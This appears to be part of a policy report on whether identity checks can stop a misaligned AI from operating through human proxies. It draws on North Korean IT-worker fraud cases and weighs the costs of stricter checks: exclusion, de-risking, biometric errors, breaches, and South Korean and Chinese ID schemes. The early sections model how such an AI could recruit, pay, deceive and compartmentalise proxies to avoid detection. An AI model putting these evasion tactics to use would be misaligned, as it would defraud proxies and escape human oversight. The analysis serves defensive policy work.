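The main reply to the displacement objection is that switching to human proxies has drawbacks for the AI. Proxies cost money, work at human speed, and may cheat the AI, report it, or become witnesses.

The cost of human helpers looks like a weak constraint on an AI that earns well. Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850, according to Fortune (2025), or about 1% of what the scheme brought in. The six American helpers in the Wang case received nearly $700,000, or up to 14% of what that scheme brought in. An AI that makes $200 a week from blog posts couldn't hire anyone for long at $60 an hour. But it might not need to pay in advance, because some of the third parties who receive North Korean workers' wages take their fee from those wages.

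Paying the proxy by commission creates a different problem, because the proxy holds the money and can keep it. The AI can't sue and can hardly go to the police. North Korean workers have used threats of violence to get paid, and have hired people to deliver some of the threats in person. An AI that did the same would need more human helpers and would give the people it threatened a strong reason to call the police.

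Human speed matters most when a job requires ongoing human work, such as receiving the laptops and keeping them running. Opening an account might take a proxy an hour, but software could then use it for months. When recruiting people, an AI could also exchange messages with a thousand candidates at once.

The risk of exposure grows with the number of proxies. Suppose each one has a 1% chance per month of exposing the operation, by accident or on purpose, and that any exposure ends it. The chance that it survives for t months with n proxies is

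0.99ⁿᵗ

which for a year is about 55% with five proxies and 0.2% with 50. That would be a severe limit on scale.

The real cases suggest that the risk can be lower. The formula gives a network of six helpers about a 7% chance of surviving 45 months, and the Wang network was roughly that size and lasted roughly that long. Either it was lucky or its helpers were safer than the example assumes. But the networks that reach court are the ones that lasted long enough to do serious damage, so the average helper may be less reliable than these were.

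An AI could also keep its proxies apart, so that if it lost one, it would lose only that proxy's accounts. It would then have to recruit and manage each of them separately, without anyone like Kejia Wang to run the operation locally.

Witnesses have been of limited use against the North Korean organisers. When the two Wangs were sentenced in April 2026, eight other defendants were still at large. The authorities had seized 29 financial accounts, but these held tens of thousands of dollars, while the scheme had brought in over $5 million. A witness might be more useful against an AI if they knew something that led to the machine it was running on, because a server company can shut down a machine without arresting anybody.

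### Which proxies could a check warn?

Proxies differ in how much they know. Kejia Wang knew the former classmate came from North Korea. Other helpers know they are fronting for someone but believe a false story about who it is. The FBI describes recruiters who pose as Chinese workers needing a temporary US presence, or as people displaced by the war in Ukraine. The reclusive millionaire's assistant from the earlier example may not realise they are fronting for anybody. The 68 people whose identities Chapman's clients used weren't proxies, because they never agreed to take part.

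A bank could ask every applicant in plain words whether someone else will give instructions about the account, and explain that lending an account to a stranger can be a crime. An applicant who already knows this will lie, so the question can only make them more afraid of getting caught. Chapman's prison sentence is a better deterrent than Britain's small fines for late verification, but only for people who hear of it and think it could happen to them.

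Asking who will give the instructions is much more useful with people who believe a false story. A helper who thinks they are doing a refugee a favour may back out if the bank warns them that the favour is illegal. Someone who thinks they are a millionaire's assistant has no reason to lie and might answer that their employer will give the instructions, and the bank can then ask to speak to the employer. The bank can give the warning and ask the question without knowing that an AI is involved.

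The warning has to reach the victim of identity theft rather than the applicant, for instance through an address the bank already has on file. In Chapman's case, employers reported wages to the tax authority in the victims' names, so the government had records of jobs the victims had never held. But a notice based on those records would have come after the worker had started.

A job marketplace could also screen the tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings as suspicious, with only one false positive. They wrote the rules after studying the same listings, so the rules would do worse on new ones. A rule about the task would miss an AI whose tasks looked innocent, but it works equally well whether the client is a person or an AI, and the platform could use it to warn workers before they apply.

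Warnings would probably do more to expose an AI than to deprive it of helpers. Suppose an AI has recruited 100 people, of whom 60 believe a false story and 40 know they are fronting for a stranger. If a warning makes half of the first group and a tenth of the second back out, the AI still has 66 proxies. It can replace the other 34 by recruiting about 50 more people, since some of those would back out too. But the 34 who backed out now have reason to think something is wrong. If each has a one-in-ten chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 97%. If the authorities follow up only 4% of such reports, as they did with the banks' reports in 2017, the chance that anyone investigates falls to about 13%.

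## Surveys, trials and breaches: what tighter checks cost legitimate users

A bank that adds a question or a face scan to catch an AI's human proxy has to require it of every applicant, and almost all of them are honest. Some honest applicants won't be able to pass, and those who do will leave behind data that a thief can steal or a government can use to track them.

### People with no documents to show

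More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to 2024 data in the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. The total was 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. More than half of them are children whose births nobody registered, so a stricter check on bank accounts or servers would immediately affect fewer than 400 million people.

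About 41% of adults without ID say they can't buy a SIM card, which also shuts them out of any service that sends a code by text message. Lacking other documents can make it hard to get an ID in the first place. The World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset* reports, from an earlier edition of the data, that 46% of adults without ID in low-income countries cited the paperwork they would need to get one, 44% the distance to a registration point and 40% the cost.

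Far more people, 2.9 billion by the World Bank's estimate, lack an ID that works online. In surveyed countries where the government offers one, only about 32% of adults said they had it, ranging from 5% in Bolivia to 81% in Turkey. A website that required a government digital ID would turn away most adults in a typical country that has such a system.

The problem is smaller in rich countries, but it exists there too. *Who Lacks ID in America Today?* (2024), a survey report from the University of Maryland, estimates that nearly 2.6 million American citizens of voting age, just over 1%, have no government photo ID. Very few of them are trying to rent a thousand chips, but many need a bank account or a phone, so the harm from excluding them depends heavily on which services must check ID.

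### Fingerprints for food rations

The best evidence on the effects of tightening a government identity check comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Licensed dealers there sell heavily subsidised food to households with ration cards. In 2016 the state began requiring a household member to give a fingerprint at the shop, where a machine compared it with records in Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID system. The state introduced the machines in a random order, so *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) could compare areas that had them with areas still waiting.

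The fingerprint check alone didn't reduce theft. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits.

The check did so little because few recipients were fictitious. Dealers mostly stole by giving real people less than their entitlement, and a fingerprint proves only that the customer was there. A bank that checks the face of an AI's human proxy has a similar problem, because a face match doesn't reveal that the person is acting for the AI.

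In 2017 the state started using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and delivered that much less. Theft then fell sharply. But some dealers no longer had that grain, and they passed part of the shortage on to their customers. Roughly four fifths of the cut in government supplies was absorbed by reduced theft, and one fifth by households receiving less. During the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point.

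Muralidharan and colleagues mostly blame how the state managed the transition, and their other work supports this view. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar's review of their research also discusses biometric smartcards that Andhra Pradesh used to pay pensions and wages for public work. Payments there became faster and less corrupt, and people didn't lose access, partly because officials could still pay someone who had no card. The researchers first advise governments to build in safeguards.

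Such safeguards may not last or reach everyone. LibTech India (2026), an advocacy group, reports continuing Aadhaar-related exclusions from several welfare programmes in rural areas, in states including Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand. It blames failed fingerprint readings, poor infrastructure and complaint systems that don't work. Because an advocacy group looks for cases of harm, its reports can't establish how common exclusion is, but they do show that it outlasted the transition.

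These checks controlled access to food, so being excluded did more harm than being turned away by a cloud company would. The Jharkhand case is still informative because asking for fingerprints excluded some people without catching anyone, and theft fell only later, when officials acted on the records. That fits the earlier calculation, in which following up failed checks mattered as much as how strict the checks were.

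### Customers that banks would rather not have

People with valid documents can also lose their accounts. In "de-risking", a bank drops or refuses a whole group of customers because it thinks the group is too risky or too expensive to monitor. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) identifies small money-transfer companies, charities working in dangerous places and foreign banks in poor regions as the customers most affected.

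The cause is largely cost. Suppose a small charity that sends money to Syria brings a bank $300 a year in fees, and the extra monitoring costs $1,000. The bank loses $700 a year even if the charity is honest, and it also takes a small chance of an enormous fine. Closing the account is the cheapest way to comply. Similarly, the banks in the email experiment refused more of the risky customers instead of asking them more questions.

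Surveys suggest this is common. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over money-laundering risk in the preceding years. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, about two thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported trouble with their banks. This was mostly delayed transfers or extra paperwork, but about one in ten had been refused an account.

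De-risking is hard to count, even in more recent British data. UK banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 in 2016–17, according to figures the Financial Conduct Authority released under freedom-of-information law. Parliament's Treasury Committee found in 2024 that eight banks had closed more than 140,000 business accounts in a year, or 2.7% of the total. The banks attributed only about 4,200 of these closures to "risk appetite", the category closest to de-risking. Many of the others must have been ordinary, such as closures of unused accounts. But banks categorise closures differently and often can't tell customers about suspected crime, so some de-risking is probably recorded under other categories.

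Britain has responded by requiring banks to give customers 90 days' notice and an explanation before closing a newly opened account. The rule has exceptions for suspected serious crime, and a bank would presumably apply them to a suspected AI.

A legal duty to keep out misaligned AIs could also cause de-risking. Without a list of warning signs, banks might screen for the kind of company an AI would plausibly run: a new online business with a foreign director, few staff, income in cryptocurrency and large server bills. Thousands of honest start-ups and freelancers fit that description. If the fine for serving an AI were large and the revenue from each start-up small, a bank could be better off refusing them all.

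### Faces that software matches less well

Errors also fall unevenly among people who have an ID and whom the bank wants to serve. NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on more than 18 million photographs for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019). Many of the algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often in some groups as in others. With good photographs, these false matches were usually most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese companies did well on East Asian faces, which suggests the training data matter.

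A bank may turn away an honest applicant when the algorithm fails to match two pictures of the same person. The rate of this error varied less between demographic groups, often by a factor of less than three. The alarming factor of 100 in the NIST tests therefore mostly concerns whom an impostor could impersonate, and the unfairness to honest bank customers is smaller. The algorithms tested are also at least seven years old, and the best ones have improved a lot since then.

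Wrong matches do exclude honest people when an issuer uses faces to make sure that nobody enrols twice, as an issuer of personhood credentials might. The software then compares each new person with everyone already enrolled. If the chance of a wrong match with any one of them is f, and N people have enrolled, the chance that the system wrongly rejects a newcomer as a duplicate is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If the chance f of two different people wrongly matching is one in a billion, and 12 million people are enrolled, about 1.2% of newcomers would be wrongly matched to someone already enrolled. In a group with ten times that rate of wrong matches, about 11% would be. World scans irises partly because they distinguish people much better than faces do, but a government building a similar system from its passport photographs would have to deal with these wrong matches.

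Retrying helps less than it could, because the same person comes back with the same face, cheap phone and dim room, and fails again. If errors were independent, someone with a 3% chance of rejection would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing twice. If many services buy the same software, a person who fails at one will fail at all of them.

### A thousand people for each AI

Even a low error rate produces many rejections when almost every applicant is a real person. Suppose 1 applicant in 100,000 is a misaligned AI and the check wrongly rejects 1% of real people. Out of 100,000 applicants, the number of real people turned away is

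99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

so the check turns away about 1,000 people for each AI applicant, even if it catches every AI. Someone who fails the check has about a 0.1% chance of being an AI, which is too low for a bank's staff to treat a failure as evidence of much.

| Assumption | Real people turned away for each AI stopped |
|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 |
| Half the AIs pass by using a human proxy | 2,000 |
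| As above, but appeals clear 90% of the real people | 100 |
| Only 1 applicant in 10 million is an AI | 100,000 |
| Only large compute orders face the check, and 1 buyer in 1,000 is an AI | 10 |

None of these base rates comes from data, because nobody knows how many misaligned AIs will apply for anything. The last row depends on misaligned AIs being much more common among buyers of large amounts of compute than among ordinary bank customers. That seems likely if an AI wants chips, but an AI that needs only a small server wouldn't appear in that row.

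Whether 1,000 rejections are too many depends on what happens to those people. If each of them gets the account after a 20-minute video call, stopping one AI takes about 330 hours of their time, plus the staff's. That would be well worth it if the AI were dangerous and had nowhere else to go. It would be much harder to justify if 50 of the 1,000 never got an account and the AI got one from another bank the next day.

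Banks already turn people away to stop fraud, so an assessment of tighter checks aimed at AI should count only the extra rejections they cause and weigh those against the extra fraud they prevent.

Apart from narrowing the check, appeals make the biggest difference in the table. But the staff who hear them need evidence, which usually means asking the rejected person for more documents.

### Seventy thousand photographs of ID

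Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, offered this kind of appeal to users it had judged too young, who could send a photograph of their ID for review. In October 2025 it revealed that hackers had stolen data from a customer support contractor. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the breach may have exposed the ID photographs of about 70,000 users. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photographs, which Discord disputed.

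The exact cause is also in dispute. Fortune (2026) quotes Discord as saying that the breach was of a contractor, 5CA, and not of Discord itself. 5CA denied that hackers had broken into its systems and suggested that human error might have been the cause. The hackers said they had got in through a support worker's account. In all of these versions, the weak point was the people and software handling the exceptions. The victims included adults who had sent their ID only to correct a mistake about their age.

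The theft affected seventy thousand people, well under one in a thousand of Discord's users. It was small partly because most users had never sent their ID. If a rule had made every user send one, the same hackers could have reached far more photographs.

How long a firm keeps the pictures matters nearly as much. When Discord later tested another identity company, Persona, it said that the information users submitted could be stored for up to seven days before deletion. A firm that checks 1,000 people a day would hold documents from about 7,000 people at any time if it kept them for seven days, and from about 1.8 million if it kept them for five years.

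The risk of a leak also grows with the number of firms that hold a copy of someone's ID. If 50 firms each hold a copy, and each has an independent 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that at least one copy leaks that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Extending identity checks from banks to cloud companies, marketplaces and social networks increases the number of copies.

### Stolen identities at the next check

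A leak like this harms the people in the photographs and also makes impersonation easier. Every identity check relies on something the real person has and an impostor lacks, and a breach gives some of it to impostors. The North Korean IT workers in Chapman's case got their jobs with stolen identities.

In 2015, the US tax authority, the IRS, learned that criminals were using personal data stolen elsewhere to see taxpayers' old returns on its website. The site showed the returns to anyone who could answer questions about the taxpayer, so each breach at another organisation made the check weaker. The IRS eventually estimated that the criminals might have reached the records of more than 700,000 people.

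In the earlier example, an AI that passed 20% of checks and had a 5% chance of exposure at each failure had about a 16% chance of getting ten accounts. If stolen documents raised its chance of passing to 40%, its chance of getting all ten would rise to about 49%. So if a bank tightened its check by collecting better pictures, and those pictures were then stolen, the theft could make the AI's task easier at every bank that still relied on pictures.

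A good liveness check limits this damage, because a stolen photograph of a passport isn't enough to pass it. But if each breach pushes firms to add another check, honest applicants have one more stage they can fail. And after a theft, people can't replace their face or fingerprints as they can a passport or password.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea went furthest among democracies in making people identify themselves online, and it later reversed course. After several notorious cases of online abuse around 2005, parliament passed a law in January 2007 that made large websites verify the identity of anyone who posted. Users could still appear under a nickname, but the website had to know, or be able to find out, who they were. It also had to keep the verification data until six months after the post came down, which could mean keeping it indefinitely if the post stayed up.

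In practice, most websites sent the user's name and resident registration number, a lifelong national ID number, to a credit-rating agency for confirmation. The rule first applied to portals with at least 300,000 daily users and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for all sites, and coverage rose from 37 websites in 2008 to 153 in 2009 and 167 in 2010.

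Any effect on abuse was modest, and studies disagree about whether there was one. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) reports a study by the Korean regulator that found malicious comments fell from 13.9% of messages in 2007 to 13.0% a year later.

Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, found a larger effect. They counted posts on two political forums that contained any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and did the same for those periods in 2006, when nothing had changed.

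| Forum | Year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users have nicknames | 2007 (law) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Users have nicknames | 2006 (no law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Users show real names | 2007 (law) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Users show real names | 2006 (no law) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the nickname forum, swearing fell by more than a quarter in 2007, whereas it had risen over the same weeks of 2006. On the forum that already displayed real names, the law made little difference. This is what we would expect if people behave better when they think somebody can identify them.

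It is less clear that individuals changed their behaviour. Cho and Kim followed people who had sworn in posts before the law took effect. Those who posted once a month became less likely to swear again, but the heaviest posters became more likely to. Some of the overall improvement may have come from a change in who was posting. The law also changed less than its name suggests, because most large Korean websites already verified new users at sign-up.

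Woo, Na and Choi (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of the Real-Name System on Internet Bulletin Boards*, found that after the real-name rule came in, fewer people took part, they wrote fewer posts and comments, and they deleted more of what they had written, while slander and swearing in posts did not decline. According to Cho and Kim, that study covered only ten days on either side of the change. Cho and Kim found no lasting fall in participation on the two forums they studied, though daily posts on the nickname forum fell by 16% in the first three weeks.

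The rule had a limited effect because it reminded people that the police could find them, a reminder that would do little to deter an AI.

### Thirty-five million records

In July 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of Nate, a popular South Korean portal, and Cyworld, the country's largest social network, equivalent to about 70% of the population. AP's *SKorea* (2011) reports that the stolen data included names, passwords and national ID numbers, and that the sites' operator traced the attack to computers in China. According to IAPP (2011), an association of privacy professionals, malicious software on the operator's systems caused the breach. Investigators later found that the software had arrived through an update to an ordinary file-compression program.

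Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, argued that the real-name law made the breach worse. That is probably right, but the law was not the only cause, since the big sites had been collecting registration numbers before it existed. The law gave them a legal reason to keep collecting and extended the practice to many smaller sites.

Other Korean companies lost data around the same time. Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023) says stolen identity records eventually outnumbered the country's population. By then the rule had undermined itself, because a name and a registration number proved very little when strangers could have both.

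On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule. Its decision, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5*, accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim, but found that the rule did too little good to justify the harm it did. The regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. People who wanted to hide could use someone else's name and number, and others had moved to foreign websites or social networks that the law didn't cover. Koreans abroad and foreigners without a registration number couldn't post at all. The judges also thought that the police could usually trace offenders by other means, such as internet addresses.

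That last argument is weaker when the user is an AI, which might have no home connection to trace. The rest of the court's reasoning still applies quite well.

### China's national network number

China has taken almost the opposite lesson from breaches like South Korea's. Its online platforms have long had to know their users' real names, which left copies of identity documents with thousands of companies. In July 2025 it introduced a national service that verifies people centrally. Under the draft rules, as Chinese Human Rights Defenders and ARTICLE 19 (2025) describe them, people would enrol in a police app with their national ID card and a face scan, then receive a "web number" to use in place of their name. If someone logs in this way, the platform must not store their real identity.

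The scheme is officially voluntary and has grown quickly. Xinhua's *6 million cyberspace IDs granted in China* (2025) reported 6 million users shortly before the official launch. By July 2026, 40 million people had enrolled and the service had handled 280 million verifications for more than 530 apps and websites, according to the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security (2026). Enrolled users are still a small minority of the more than a billion Chinese people online.

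This design deals with one of the costs, because a hacker who breaks into a shopping site finds web numbers and not passports. But the ministry runs the service that connects those numbers to people, so it is well placed to track one person from site to site, and a breach of the central system would be worse than a breach of any single company.

A national cyber ID also gives the state a way to cut someone off online. A critic quoted in Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) points out that someone banned from one platform could previously still use the others, but that revoking their certificate could "effectively erase your entire online existence". This power would be very useful for shutting down a misaligned AI, but it would work equally well against a journalist.

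In November 2026 the Chinese government issued final rules for a second system, which it calls distributed digital identity. The Cyberspace Administration's June 2026 draft made enrolment voluntary and had the police verify individuals, with separate arrangements for companies, public bodies, industrial equipment and goods. Users could issue credentials authorising someone to act for them. Chinese Human Rights Defenders expects the rules to erode what is left of online anonymity (*China*, 2026).

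### Who may look up an owner

Company ownership registers raise a narrower privacy question, because they cover only people who own or control companies. A 2018 EU directive required member states to open their registers to the general public. A company and an owner in Luxembourg challenged this, and on 22 November 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled the requirement invalid. Its *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20* (2022) describes the interference with owners' rights as neither limited to what was strictly necessary nor proportionate to the aim.

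The court objected that anyone in the world could look up what a person owned, and that once someone had copied the information, the owner could do little about how they used it. William Fry, an Irish law firm, reports that several countries, including Ireland, suspended access to their registers after the ruling.

Banks and investigators kept their access, so the ruling does little to hinder an official search for an AI's companies. It most affects outsiders who have a good reason to look. Tom, the developer from the earlier example, might want to look up the European company behind an investor who has written to him. He would now have to show a legitimate interest and wait for a decision before seeing information that anyone could see in 2021.

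### Three ways to lower the cost

People who favour tighter checks have answers to much of this. Each of their proposals deals with some of the costs and leaves others.

| Proposal | Cost it mostly removes | Costs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that websites can't link | Tracking across websites | Exclusion at enrolment, and pressure to ask for proof more often |
| Checks only on high-risk purchases | Exclusion and delay for most people | Both of these for the affected buyers, and pressure to lower the threshold |
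| Neither side keeps the data | Large thefts of identity records | Exclusion, and harder appeals and investigations |

A proof like the one Maria's phone produced shows a website only that she is a distinct person. If the issuer can't track her either, as Adler and colleagues require, she has much more privacy than under the Chinese system, which hides a user's identity only from the platform. But she still has to enrol, and a private proof doesn't help someone who lacks documents or whose face the issuer's software confuses with another person's.

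Better privacy protection may also make identity checks more common. Asking for a passport annoys customers and creates a liability, which discourages websites from asking without a reason. When the proof takes one tap and reveals nothing, even a recipe site has little reason not to ask. People without a credential would then be shut out of far more of the internet than under a clumsier system.

Limiting checks to dangerous purchases, as Egan and Heim propose for compute and Ball for synthetic DNA, avoids most of the exclusion because hardly anyone without an ID buys either. It also improves the base rate, as the last row of the earlier table shows, which makes it the most attractive of the three proposals. However, it does not cover the small servers and ordinary accounts that might be enough for an AI.

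If a cloud company confirms a customer's identity and then deletes the data, hackers can't steal it, but investigators can't later find out whose name was on an account that an AI used. As a compromise, the company could keep an encrypted record that it can't read, with the key held by a court or another independent body. A thief would then have to steal both the record and the key. Banks have to keep identity records for years, so this option is mainly open to cloud companies and websites.

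None of this helps much with exclusion, which needs other remedies, such as free documents, offices that people can reach, and staff who can make exceptions. Allowing exceptions creates a risk, though, because a human proxy or an impostor can ask for one too.

The pressure to widen an identity check is more political than technical. Aadhaar began as a voluntary way to get welfare, and LibTech India now calls it a near-mandatory gateway to most public services. South Korea's rule covered more than four times as many websites by 2010 as in 2008. In China, 25 laws, regulations and policy documents now mention a service that is officially voluntary. Egan and Heim's compute threshold would also have to fall as training gets cheaper.

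A legislature can write limits into the law at the start, such as a list of permitted uses and an expiry date, and courts can enforce them. South Korea's Constitutional Court has since accepted a narrower rule. In December 2022 it upheld identity checks for message boards run by public institutions, but four of the nine judges thought even this went too far (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*).
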